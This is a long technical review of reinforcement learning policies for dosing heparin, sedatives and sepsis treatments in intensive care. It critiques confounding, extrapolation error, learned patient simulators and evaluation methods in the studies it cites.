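Nobody had treated patients with the policy, so Lin and colleagues asked whether patients did better when their clinicians happened to give doses close to those it recommended. They defined distance as the recommended dose minus the given dose, averaged over the patient's treatment. A positive distance means the patient got less heparin than recommended, on average.

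They first sorted patients into five groups by distance. In both hospitals, the group with distances nearest zero had the highest average reward. They then fitted regressions to adjust for differences between patients, such as age, weight and SOFA score, a measure of organ failure.

| Hospital | Outcome | Distance used | Coefficient | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC | Average reward | Absolute | −0.1235 | −0.15 to −0.10 |
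| Emory | Average reward | Absolute | −0.0198 | −0.030 to −0.008 |
| Emory | Clotting complication | Signed | +0.0146 | 0.007 to 0.022 |
| Emory | Bleeding complication | Signed | −0.0282 | −0.036 to −0.021 |

Lin standardised the MIMIC variables, so the first coefficient means that reward falls by about 0.12 for each standard deviation of distance. Nearly every result earns 1 or −1, so this is equivalent to about 6 percentage points less time in range. The average reward was −0.35, which corresponds to being in range about a third of the time. The Emory reward scale is less than half as wide as the MIMIC scale, but even after adjusting for this, the association at Emory is only about a third as strong.

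Lin and colleagues concluded that following the recommendations would probably have improved outcomes. Liu and colleagues repeated this conclusion in their review and described the improvement as fewer clotting and bleeding complications. The regressions do not support either statement.

### A constant dose would pass the same test

The two complication regressions use the signed difference between the dose given and the recommended dose. As the dose rises, clots become less common and bleeding becomes more common, both below and above the recommendation. Neither regression puts the lowest risk at the recommended dose, so neither gives a reason to prefer that dose to a higher or lower one.

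Suppose clinicians gave three patients an average of 800, 1,200 and 1,600 units an hour, and a policy recommended 1,200 to everyone. The distances are +400, 0 and −400. A policy that recommended a dangerous 5,000 units an hour to everyone would have distances of +4,200, +3,800 and +3,400. The differences between patients are the same, so the regression would return the same coefficient and p-value for both policies, and only the intercept would change. The coefficient shows only that less heparin is associated with more clots and more heparin with more bleeding.

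The learned policy's doses may have varied less than the clinicians' did. In Lin's example patients from Emory, the policy tended to start low-standard patients on more heparin than the clinicians did, and high-standard patients on less. The low standard was used for 81% of the patients who got far less heparin than the policy recommended, and the high standard for 81% of those who got far more. The distance between the given and recommended doses therefore partly reflects which standard the clinician chose, and that choice depended on the patient's risk of bleeding and clotting. The regressions adjust for a history of clots or bleeding, but not for the standard.

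Clotting complications were common in both groups. Lin suggests that the first group received too little heparin, and that the second group's clots may have come from factors that preceded treatment. This is plausible, but it means that distance does not isolate the effect of the dose.

The thesis also includes a regression on pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) in MIMIC, which the paper leaves out. Its distance coefficient is +0.14, which Lin takes to mean that patients who got less heparin than recommended had more embolisms. But the intercept is +2.40, which implies a 92% probability of embolism for an average patient, when only 229 of the 2,598 patients (9%) had one. The numbers would fit if the model was predicting the absence of an embolism, in which case the coefficient would mean that patients who got less heparin than recommended had fewer embolisms.

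The reward regressions use absolute distance, so they at least test whether patients near the recommended dose did better. But a policy that recommended the same near-average dose to everyone could produce this result too. Clinicians change the infusion when a test is out of range, so patients who are hard to control tend to end up with both unusual doses and low rewards. The regressions do not adjust for earlier clotting results. Averaging the signed differences also lets errors cancel. For example, a patient who got 600 units an hour too much on the first day and 600 too little on the second has a distance of zero.

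### U-shaped curves in other studies

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) draws a similar conclusion from plots of mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality is lowest when the difference is near zero and rises on both sides, which the paper presents as a sign that the policy may be valid.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC to check this kind of plot against two obviously bad policies, one that picked doses at random and one that never gave any treatment. Both produced the same U-shaped curves as the learned policy, and for vasopressors the three policies were indistinguishable.

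For the no-treatment policy, the distance from the clinician's dose is the size of that dose, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often (confounding by indication). The other policies looked similar because of how the doses were binned. One bin meant no drug and the other four held equal numbers of doses, but most doses were small and a few were very large. On the scale of the plot, the typical dose in every bin except the highest was close to zero, so most recommendations were nearly the same as no treatment.

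The confounding affects Lin and colleagues' study, but the second problem does not, because they did not put doses in bins. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such measures and asking expert clinicians to check the policy instead.

The method is still in use. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for tube feeding on 11,378 MIMIC patients. After adjusting for age, sex, weight and SOFA score, they found that mortality was higher the further patients' actual feeding was from the policy's recommendations. As a useful control, they also measured distance from a random policy and found no such association. They state that their data cannot establish cause and effect.

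That control is weaker than it looks. Tan and colleagues divide calories, protein and water into four levels each. A level picked evenly at random is on average 1.5 levels away from both the lowest and the highest level. Patients who got very little are therefore as far from the random policy as patients who got a great deal, so a simple link between the amount given and mortality would not show up. A policy that recommends the same amount to everyone would be a better control, because distance from it follows the amount given.

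*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* compares two policies in a similar way. Agreement between clinicians and the policy was associated with lower mortality for only one of the two, and the difference came largely from the sedative propofol. That policy also tended to prescribe lower doses. If sicker patients get more propofol, a low-dose policy will agree with clinicians mostly about the healthier patients, and would look good for that reason alone.

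### Stopping the infusion, and the large gaps

Lin and colleagues report two faults in their policy. Under Emory's protocol, when the heparin level reaches 0.9, nurses stop the infusion for two hours and restart it at a lower rate, but the policy only reduced the dose.

This is probably not extrapolation error, because the records include decisions by clinicians to stop infusions. Lin and colleagues suspect the reward is the cause, and suggest a larger penalty for overdosing patients who are at risk of bleeding. They also note that a policy with continuous output tends to change its recommendations gradually, whereas the protocol stops the infusion at a threshold. For a patient who has already had too much heparin, a gradual reduction prolongs an unnecessary risk of bleeding.

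The second fault is an occasional large gap between the recommended and the given dose. Lin and colleagues planned to read the patients' charts to find out why, and expected to find clinical factors missing from the data and delays in responding to test results. Both explanations are plausible, but an actor that has moved to a dose whose value the critic overestimates would produce the same gaps. The paper does not report how often similar patients had received the recommended doses, so readers cannot tell whether a gap reflects a better dose that clinicians missed or an extrapolation error.

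Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only decisions they have enough data to evaluate, and to prefer policies similar to what physicians already do. A later heparin study, *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), builds such a restriction into the algorithm. Lin and colleagues described a prospective test of their policy as ongoing, but in 2020 Liu and colleagues found no prospective evaluation of any reinforcement learning algorithm in intensive care.

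## Propofol and fentanyl: a DDPG policy trained and tested in a learned patient model

Lin and colleagues could not observe how patients would respond to the doses their policy chose. In *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021) tried to solve this problem with a neural network that predicts a patient's response to any dose. They both trained and tested their DDPG policy on the network's predictions.

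### Patients, doses and reward

The data cover 1,757 MIMIC-IV patients who received both propofol and fentanyl, all of whom survived. The researchers left out patients with severe respiratory failure or severe brain injury, whose sedation needs are unusual. They divided each stay into hours and kept 351 patients, with 55,493 hours of data, for testing.

The policy sets the doses of both drugs every hour from a state of 14 variables, including age, sex, blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen levels and ventilator readings. The state does not include the patient's current sedation score or the doses already given. Two patients with the same 14 values therefore get the same doses, even if one is agitated and the other cannot be woken.

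Nurses score sedation on the Riker Sedation–Agitation Scale, which runs from 1 (unarousable) through 4 (calm and cooperative) to 7 (dangerously agitated). The target score is 3 to 4. Mean arterial pressure also has a target, 65 to 85 mmHg, because propofol widens blood vessels and can lower blood pressure too far. The reward applies the heparin formula to each target, with the new limits, and subtracts 0.02 times the amount of drug given. The reward is zero if the patient's total deviation from the two targets has not shrunk since the previous hour.

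As printed, the sedation term of this reward peaks at −0.51, because the heparin curve reaches 1 only when the target range is wide, and the sedation target is one point wide. A patient with ideal sedation whose blood pressure rises from 55 to 62 earns about −1.4 before the dose penalty, while one whose pressure stays at 55 earns 0. The formulas may contain misprints, but if the code matches them, the reward gave the policy little incentive to correct low blood pressure in steps.

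### A network in place of the patient

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Eghbali and colleagues let the actor choose the doses and added exploration noise to them, as in the original DDPG algorithm. A three-layer network predicts the patient's next state, and the prediction goes into the replay buffer in place of a real outcome.

The policy can now try a dose and get a result, but extrapolation error remains because the network that predicts the result learned from the same records. When no similar patient received a dose, the network's prediction for it is an extrapolation. In the earlier three-dose example, the true outcome at 20 units corrected the critic. A straight-line model of the patient would instead return the same inflated 2.08, and the critic would train on it as if a patient had really received the dose. The noise makes such cases more common because it moves the actor away from doses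 it already uses.

### The results

| Measure in the test patients | Learned policy (predicted) | Clinicians (recorded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time with blood pressure outside target | 17.8% | 44.7% |
| Time with sedation score outside target | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 75.0 ± 4.5 | 85.3 ± 28.4 |
| Mean sedation score | 3.42 ± 0.07 | 3.47 ± 1.04 |
| Mean propofol dose (units not given) | 10.5 | 24.2 |
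| Mean fentanyl dose (units not given) | 15.9 | 15.1 |

Eghbali and colleagues describe the policy as 26% better than clinicians at managing blood pressure and 8% better at managing sedation, though these figures are differences in percentage points. They report that the differences are statistically significant, but a significance test cannot correct for comparing predicted patients with real ones.

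Real measurements scatter because patients cough, cuffs slip, and one nurse records a 5 where another would record a 4. A network of this kind usually learns to predict something close to the average outcome, without the scatter, so its predictions stay within a target much more easily. A network that ignored the dose and predicted the clinicians' average score of 3.47 every hour would put sedation within the target 100% of the time.

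The predicted sedation scores have a small spread, 0.07 against 1.04, as one would expect from such smoothing. But the two numbers may not measure the same thing. If 0.07 were the spread of hourly scores, less than 3% of hours could fall outside the target, and the reported figure is 8.7%. The 0.07 may be the spread of the patients' averages.

The recorded data also seem to contain gross errors. In the paper's summary of patients by sedation level, one group's heart rate is 89 ± 477 and another's diastolic blood pressure is 69 ± 625. Spreads that large are possible only if some entries are physically impossible. Such errors in the recorded blood pressures would make the clinicians' results look worse without affecting the policy's.

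It is also unclear whether clinicians were aiming for these targets. Mean arterial pressure averaged 88 mmHg in patients scored as calm and cooperative, already above the upper limit. Eghbali and colleagues assume that the staff meant to keep patients within both ranges, but acknowledge that some procedures require deeper sedation.

A fairer comparison would run the clinicians' recorded doses through the same network and compare the predictions with those for the policy's doses. It would also show how well the network reproduces what happened to those patients. The paper reports no check of the network's accuracy at unusual doses, where the policy depends on it most.

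### Less propofol and lower blood pressure

The clinicians' average blood pressure of 85.3 lies just outside the target, and the policy's predicted average is ten points lower, so smoothing does not explain the result. The policy gave less than half as much propofol as the clinicians and slightly more fentanyl. Since propofol lowers blood pressure, one would expect a higher pressure. The predicted sedation score is also a little lower, meaning deeper sedation, although the patients got much less sedative. Eghbali and colleagues call the lower scores reasonable because less medication leads to less sedation, but on this scale less sedation means a higher score.

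A policy might achieve some of this by giving propofol to different patients, but confounding by indication is a simpler explanation. Clinicians tend to give less propofol to patients whose blood pressure is low or who are already deeply sedated. A network fitted to their records could learn that small doses go with low blood pressure and deep sedation, and then predict both whenever the policy chooses a small dose.

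Other learned patient models have got the direction of a drug's effect wrong. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, fitted several kinds of network to 143 exercise sessions recorded by 78 people with type 1 diabetes. They then gave each network three alternatives, such as no extra insulin, 2.5 units or 5 units, and tested whether it could predict which would leave glucose highest. Most of the networks did no better than guessing, which is wrong two times in three, although they predicted the recorded glucose values better than a simulator built from physiological equations. People take insulin when they eat, so a network can learn that insulin raises glucose or that carbohydrate lowers it. Penalizing the networks during training for getting the known order of effects wrong greatly reduced these errors. A sedation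 model could use the same kind of penalty, because the direction of propofol's effects is known.

Comparing predictions with individual charts can expose such faults too. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt a published sepsis system that learned its patient model from MIMIC. For one patient who was recovering well from heart surgery, the policy recommended restarting large doses of fluid and a vasopressor. Clinicians had chosen that treatment in only 6 of the 632 recorded cases of her state. In the simulations, her blood pressure hardly changed after the vasopressor, although the real drug acts within half an hour. In two simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving it.

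Researchers still use learned patient models this way. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) scores a sepsis policy with a second network that simulates the patient, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a learned patient model to compare doses of fluid and vasopressor before prescribing. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), researchers have validated predictions for alternative treatments in hardly any system built on health records, because the records lack the outcomes needed to check those predictions.

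### A discount factor of 0.001

Eghbali and colleagues tried several discount factors and kept 0.001, which performed best on their validation patients. With this factor, a reward one hour later counts a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the policy in effect picks the dose with the best predicted result at the end of the hour.

With so little weight on future rewards, bootstrapping can add almost no error. By the bound of Kumar and colleagues, a new error of 0.1 at every decision adds up to at most 0.1001, compared with 10 at γ = 0.99. But extrapolation can still make the immediate reward wrong, because that reward depends on the predicted next state. If the network wrongly predicts an ideal blood pressure after an unusual dose, the critic learns a high value for that dose even without bootstrapping.

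Such a short horizon is also a clinical problem because propofol builds up in the body's tissues, which go on releasing it into the blood after the pump stops. A dose that leaves the patient well sedated this hour but too deeply sedated three hours later would earn nearly the full reward. The policy cannot use earlier doses to correct for this because its state does not include them.

### Pharmacological equations as grounds for extrapolation

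An older propofol controller also learned from simulated patients, but equations for the drug's movement through the body determined how those patients responded. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, used a model with three compartments. The drug enters a central compartment, passes back and forth between it and two groups of tissues, one fast and one slow, and leaves the body only from the centre. If C, F and S are the amounts of drug in the central, fast and slow compartments, then

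dC/dt = infusion rate + k₁F + k₂S − (k₃ + k₄ + k₅)C

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how quickly drug returns from the tissues, k₃ and k₄ how quickly it enters them, and k₅ how quickly the body eliminates it. Another equation models the delay in the drug's effect on the brain. A curve fitted to measurements from 18 volunteers then converts the drug concentration in the brain into a bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity.

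These equations give a reason to trust a prediction for an untried infusion rate. Drug that enters the body must stay in a compartment or leave the body, and for a patient who starts with none, doubling the infusion rate doubles the amount in every compartment at every moment. A network fitted to hospital records has no such constraint and may predict that more propofol wakes the patient. The equations can still be wrong, especially for a patient whose heart or liver is failing, but their errors come from assumptions that a pharmacologist can examine.

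Moore and colleagues trained their controller in 50 million simulated sessions. It chose one of 15 infusion rates every five seconds, and each session began with random amounts of drug in the body so that training covered both good and bad situations. They then tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with varied responses, and then on 15 healthy volunteers in an operating room. In the simulated patients, the index was within 5 points of its target for a median of 82% of the time. In the volunteers, the figure ranged from 60% to 87%.

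The equations often mispredicted how individual volunteers would respond, because some were more sensitive to propofol than the model assumed and others less. The controller compensated for these errors because it received a new measurement every five seconds and could correct its dose. This feedback probably accounts for much of its success. The policy of Eghbali and colleagues acts only once an hour and does not receive the sedation score.

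The trial is much better evidence than a score from a learned network because real people received the doses, but it is weak evidence about intensive care. The volunteers were young and had no surgery, and several fell asleep naturally during the test. Moore and colleagues point out that existing drug models describe the critically ill poorly. Liu and colleagues warn that critical illness changes how the body handles many drugs, so dosing rules from healthy volunteers may not apply to critically ill patients.

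### Penalising uncertain predictions

Where no good equations exist, a learned model may be the only option. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, argues that uncertainty must then limit the policy. MOPO, an algorithm that Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MOPO*, does this by lowering the reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

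To get u, the researchers train several networks that each predict a range of outcomes, and use the widest range as u. Suppose a familiar dose has a predicted reward of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unusual dose has 1.2 and 0.6. With λ = 1, their penalised rewards are 0.7 and 0.6, so the policy chooses the familiar dose. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.9, so it chooses the unusual one.

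Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return cannot exceed the real one if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough. They acknowledge that their estimate of u isn't guaranteed to meet the first condition, and they set λ by hand. On a four-legged robot, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) found that λ values up to 0.5 let the policy exploit the model's errors, while values of 2 or more made it overcautious. The researchers could compare settings by running the finished policies, which would be dangerous with sedated patients.

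MOPO can perform well outside its data. Given recordings of a simulated robot running, it learned to make the robot jump, and scored more than twice as high as the best recorded attempt. It is less reliable with narrow data, which hospital protocols tend to produce. On one dataset that combined expert and mediocre hopping, it scored 24 and behaviour cloning scored 112, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

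A penalty on uncertainty would also miss the fault suspected in the propofol model. If clinicians consistently gave less propofol to patients with low blood pressure, every network trained on their records could learn the same false effect and predict it with confidence, so the estimated uncertainty u would be small.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and trains a policy across many plausible models, so that it learns to adapt to whichever one is right. The policy matched the leading conservative methods on standard robot benchmarks and did best when the recorded behaviour was poor. But it adapts by trying unfamiliar actions once it is in use, which here would mean giving sedated patients doses that the records do not support.

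## Sepsis: fluids and vasopressors, in dose bins and on a continuous scale

In sepsis, blood vessels widen and blood pressure falls, so the organs may get too little blood. Doctors usually give intravenous fluid first and may then add a vasopressor. Both can do harm, and doctors do not agree on how much of each to give or when. They therefore treat similar patients differently, which gives an offline algorithm more to learn from than a strict protocol would.

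### Five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) sets up the problem as most later studies do. It uses data from 17,898 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and divides each stay into four-hour windows, with 47 measurements per window. An action combines the total fluid given in a window with the highest vasopressor rate. Each drug has one bin for no dose and four bins that hold equal numbers of the non-zero doses. This gives 5 × 5 = 25 discrete actions, so only the patient's state is continuous.

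The reward is 15 if the patient survives the hospital stay, −15 if not, and zero until then. Raghu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs a Q-value for each of the 25 actions, so it needs no actor. They also penalised Q-values outside ±15, because no patient's return can fall outside that range. This keeps the estimates from diverging, but the network can still wrongly assign a value of 14 to a rarely used dose combination.

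The researchers converted estimated returns to mortality using a curve fitted to returns and deaths under the clinicians' treatment. This gave a mortality of 13.9% for the clinicians and 11.2% for the better of two learned policies, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 3.6%, which seems to be the difference between the top of the clinicians' margin of error (14.4%) and the bottom of the policy's (10.8%).

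The policy with the best score also did badly on one of the paper's own checks, a plot of mortality against the gap between the clinicians' doses and the policy's recommendations. For fluids, mortality fell as the gap grew. Gottesman and colleagues showed that such plots are a poor test of a policy, but this one does not support the policy.

### What a dose bin hides

A bin's Q-value is an average over the doses clinicians gave within it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top vasopressor bin covers everything above 0.45 µg/kg/min and that 100 similar patients received a dose in that bin. Ninety got 0.5 and 70% of them survived, while ten got 2.0 and 20% of them survived. Survival for the whole bin is then 65%, and a check for support would count all 100 patients. But if staff followed a recommendation for this bin by giving 2.0, the relevant figure would be 20%, from ten patients.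 The 65% estimate holds only if staff keep choosing doses within the bin as they did before.

A critic that takes continuous doses must evaluate 0.5 and 2.0 separately. Its estimate at 2.0 may be bad, but researchers can at least see how few patients received that dose. With bins, the extrapolation happens when someone converts the recommended bin into a pump setting, so it doesn't appear in any calculation.

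Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had to add up the fluid from several short windows. Their top dose bin has no upper limit to add, so they used the 95th percentile of the recorded doses instead.

Recording only the highest vasopressor rate also discards duration. Ten minutes at 0.5 µg/kg/min and four hours at that rate count as the same action, although the longer infusion delivers 24 times as much of the drug.

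### The AI Clinician and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), presented the best-known system built on this grid, the AI Clinician. The system also sorts patients into 750 states. The researchers used the records to estimate how often each action in each state led to each other state. They then solved the decision process by policy iteration, which computes the return of every action, switches to the best one in each state, and repeats until nothing changes. The goal was survival at 90 days, and Komorowski gives the range of possible returns as −100 to 100.

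A table of 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 entries. An entry based on three patients is unreliable, even though no neural network extrapolates between entries. The researchers therefore limited the system to actions that clinicians had taken fairly often in each state, which is a policy constraint.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) disputed the results in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their co-author Nemati had led the 2016 heparin study. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered point by point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

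Jeter and colleagues raised the most damaging objection when they found that the evaluation method, weighted importance sampling (WIS), usually rated a policy of giving no drugs above the clinicians' own treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that WIS scores such a policy using only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy is free of this bias because it gives more vasopressor than clinicians do.

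Their explanation is surely right, but by giving it they concede that WIS can score a policy highly because of the patients it happens to match. The AI policy differs from the no-drug policy, but the patients who match the AI policy may still be healthier than average for some other reason. The reply is stronger on replication. Jeter and colleagues built their own model from 5,366 patients who all received both drugs, so their results do not directly test the original system.

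In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues report that more than 5% of clinicians' decisions matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. They take this to mean that the system avoids recommending actions that clinicians almost never took. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% of decisions or fewer matched the recommendation. Even where the share was just above 5%, the doctors who chose the recommended action may well have been treating unusual patients.

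Jeter and colleagues also asked how well the estimated transitions fit the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' treatment and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This match is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is little evidence that the model is accurate for the disputed transitions, those that follow the AI policy's choices.

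Another objection was that the system would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues defend using less fluid and more low-dose vasopressor, and cite a randomised trial in which early vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. The trial makes this strategy more plausible, but its patients were in septic shock, so it doesn't show how to treat patients with normal blood pressure. They also accept that the system could have learnt some incorrect decisions and is not ready for clinical use.

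### A DDPG model that outputs bins

The model in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* does not output a continuous dose, despite its name. Its actor picks one of the same 25 actions, and the paper lists continuous output as a future improvement. The study compares it with a DQN on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III:

| | DDPG-based model | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
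| Cases where the clinician gave exactly the recommended doses | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| Mortality in those cases | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Cases where the model recommended higher doses | 54.8% | 34.8% |

The DDPG-based model agrees with clinicians more often than the DQN does, as the paper emphasises, but when it disagrees, it recommends a higher dose about four times in five, compared with two in five for the DQN. Extrapolation error would produce this pattern if the critic's estimates rose with the dose. Undertreatment at the hospital would also produce it, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

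The paper also compares the 11.6% with a baseline mortality of 15.7% and reports an advantage of about 4.2 points. That baseline doesn't match the paper's table, which divides about three quarters of the cases into three groups by how far the doses differed. Deaths in the DQN's three groups amount to 17.7% of all cases, which is already above the baseline before counting any deaths in the remaining quarter. The table's totals also don't match its group rates. The groups' mortality rates, weighted by size, average 20.8% for the DDPG-based model and 23.6% for the DQN, but the table gives totals of 26.6% and 25.6%.

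The baseline may be calculated per patient and the table per four-hour window, which would give patients with long stays more weight in the table. If so, the difference between the two figures is not meaningful.

As with the low-dose sedation policy, mortality may be low where the model and the clinicians agree simply because they agree mostly about healthier patients. The researchers acknowledge that confounding can shape a plot of mortality against the difference in dose. They responded by plotting both drugs together, which does not remove the confounding. They also picked the algorithm and its settings by looking for the lowest mortality, so the same bias may have influenced that choice.

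### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome, as when sicker patients get more of a drug. An algorithm could compare equally ill patients if the record included everything the doctor saw, but records usually leave some of it out.

Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded state, but half are more seriously ill in a way that only the doctor at the bedside could see. In this invented example, the high dose is better for both groups:

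| Patients | Low dose: deaths / patients | High dose: deaths / patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less ill | 8 / 80 (10%) | 1 / 20 (5%) |
| More ill | 10 / 20 (50%) | 32 / 80 (40%) |
| All, as the algorithm sees them | 18 / 100 (18%) | 33 / 100 (33%) |

The algorithm has only the data in the bottom row, so it picks the low dose. Both doses have 100 patients, so neither is out of distribution. A policy constraint would allow either one, and a conservative method would not lower the value of one more than the other. More records from the same hospital would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. Staying within the support is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for a trustworthy estimate.

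Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, looked for a related problem in a Korean stroke registry. The policy chooses among six drug strategies, such as two antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant with a statin, so there is no dose to extrapolate. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients, with one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. Rhee trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and estimated its gain over the physicians using fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). In about 450 training runs, the gain estimated from the critics' Q-values was 5 to 131 times higher than the FQE estimate, which is a good reason not to judge a policy by its own critic.

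The reward depends mainly on a disability score that runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a separate model to predict the score from information available before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A patient predicted to score 4 who scores 3 then gets a reward of 1/6, while one predicted to score 1 who scores 3 gets −2/6. Without this correction, a reward based on the score alone would be −3/6 for both.

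| Outcome used as the reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, both minus predictions | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
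| Disability at one year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

One point of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so even the largest apparent gain is only about 0.08 of a point. The gain of 0.0101 would still have looked like solid evidence, because its E-value was 18.37. An E-value indicates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. A value of 18 is very high, though Rhee used a non-standard conversion to compute it.

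Subtracting the prediction should shift both policies' values by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged, because both policies treat the same patients and the prediction uses nothing that happens after treatment starts. Yet the gap disappeared at one year, which suggests that the gap in the evaluation network's estimates came from differences in how ill the patients were rather than from the policy. The three-month comparison is harder to interpret, because the corrected reward also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for little or no disability.

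This correction removes only the part of the prognosis that the admission record can predict. If doctors withheld a drug for a reason nobody wrote down, the bias remains, so Rhee calls the method a stress test, not a causal remedy. The lack of improvement may also be specific to this setting. More than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) already received guideline-recommended anticoagulants, which left little for a policy to improve.

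### Continuous doses and the copying of harmful practice

Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, replaced the grid with a continuous action space. They argue that coarse bins cause problems in learning and evaluating a policy, and limit how useful its recommendations can be. They report that their policy matches clinicians' performance, a more modest claim than the reductions in mortality reported for the binned policies. They also call their policy more clinically reasonable and easier to explain than earlier ones. Matching clinicians' performance on old records does not show that the policy's doses are safe where they differ from the clinicians'.

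A continuous policy can avoid that uncertainty by staying close to recorded doses, but then it may copy doses that weren't meant to keep the patient alive. When doctors and a family decide to stop life-prolonging care, staff may turn down the vasopressor while the patient is getting worse. In the records, this looks like a decision to treat severe shock with less vasopressor. Ren and Liao (2026) call copying such patterns "toxic mimicry" in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*.

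Ren and Liao trained two systems on MIMIC-III, both with continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor. MedDT is a transformer that imitates the clinicians' doses. Its inputs include the patient's earlier doses and the return still to come. HCT-RL is an actor-critic model that does not take earlier doses as input. As in other conservative methods, training lowers the critic's values for randomly drawn doses and for the actor's own doses, relative to the recorded dose. A policy constraint also penalizes the squared distance between the actor's dose and the clinician's.

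MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting the clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its FQE score was slightly higher, at 65.3 compared with 63.4.

The researchers then changed one input at a time. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and sepsis guidelines call for treatment to respond to it. For each of 15 lactate levels, they set lactate to that value in every window of the test patients' records and recorded the recommended doses. As lactate increased, HCT-RL's overall treatment intensity rose steadily, by about 10% in total. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate before partly recovering.

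This test is easy to run, and it detected a fault that both standard measures missed. The explanation is less certain. The records do not label which patients had moved to comfort care, so Ren and Liao could not remove them and check whether the pattern went away. Raising lactate while leaving earlier doses unchanged also creates histories that may never occur, such as extreme lactate with almost no treatment. MedDT takes those doses as input, so its odd response could partly be extrapolation.

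The measure of intensity also combines fluids and vasopressors, so it could fall because of less fluid alone, although the abstract describes the fall as a reduction in vasopressor. Another test gives better evidence about vasopressors. The researchers lowered blood pressure with and without worsening heart rate and lactate. On patients from MIMIC-IV, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when all three worsened together than when only blood pressure fell.

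HCT-RL passed these tests, but they check only the direction of a response, not its size. A 10% increase across nearly the whole range of lactate may be far too small. HCT-RL's training also gives extra weight to doses that were unusual for a patient's state, to reduce the influence of habit. If turning down the vasopressor was unusual among patients with high lactate, this weighting would strengthen the pattern it was supposed to suppress. Ren and Liao say a policy that passes the tests still needs prospective validation.

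### Pairing a dose with measurements taken after it

Four-hour windows create another error that can occur entirely within the support. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 52 mmHg at midnight. At one o'clock the nurse starts a vasopressor at 0.20 µg/kg/min, and by four o'clock the pressure has climbed to 74. The nurse then lowers the rate. Summarised by window, the record looks like this:

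| Window | Average pressure (mmHg) | Highest vasopressor rate (µg/kg/min) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00:00–04:00 | 66 | 0.20 |
| 04:00–08:00 | 72 | 0.05 |

The nurse set the rate to 0.20 in response to a pressure of 52, and the average pressure reached 66 partly because of the drug. If each row becomes one state and its action, the algorithm learns instead that the nurse responded to 66 with a rate of 0.20. Given a pressure of 66 at four o'clock, a policy trained on such pairs would recommend 0.20 for the next four hours, even though the nurse had good reason to cut the rate to 0.05.

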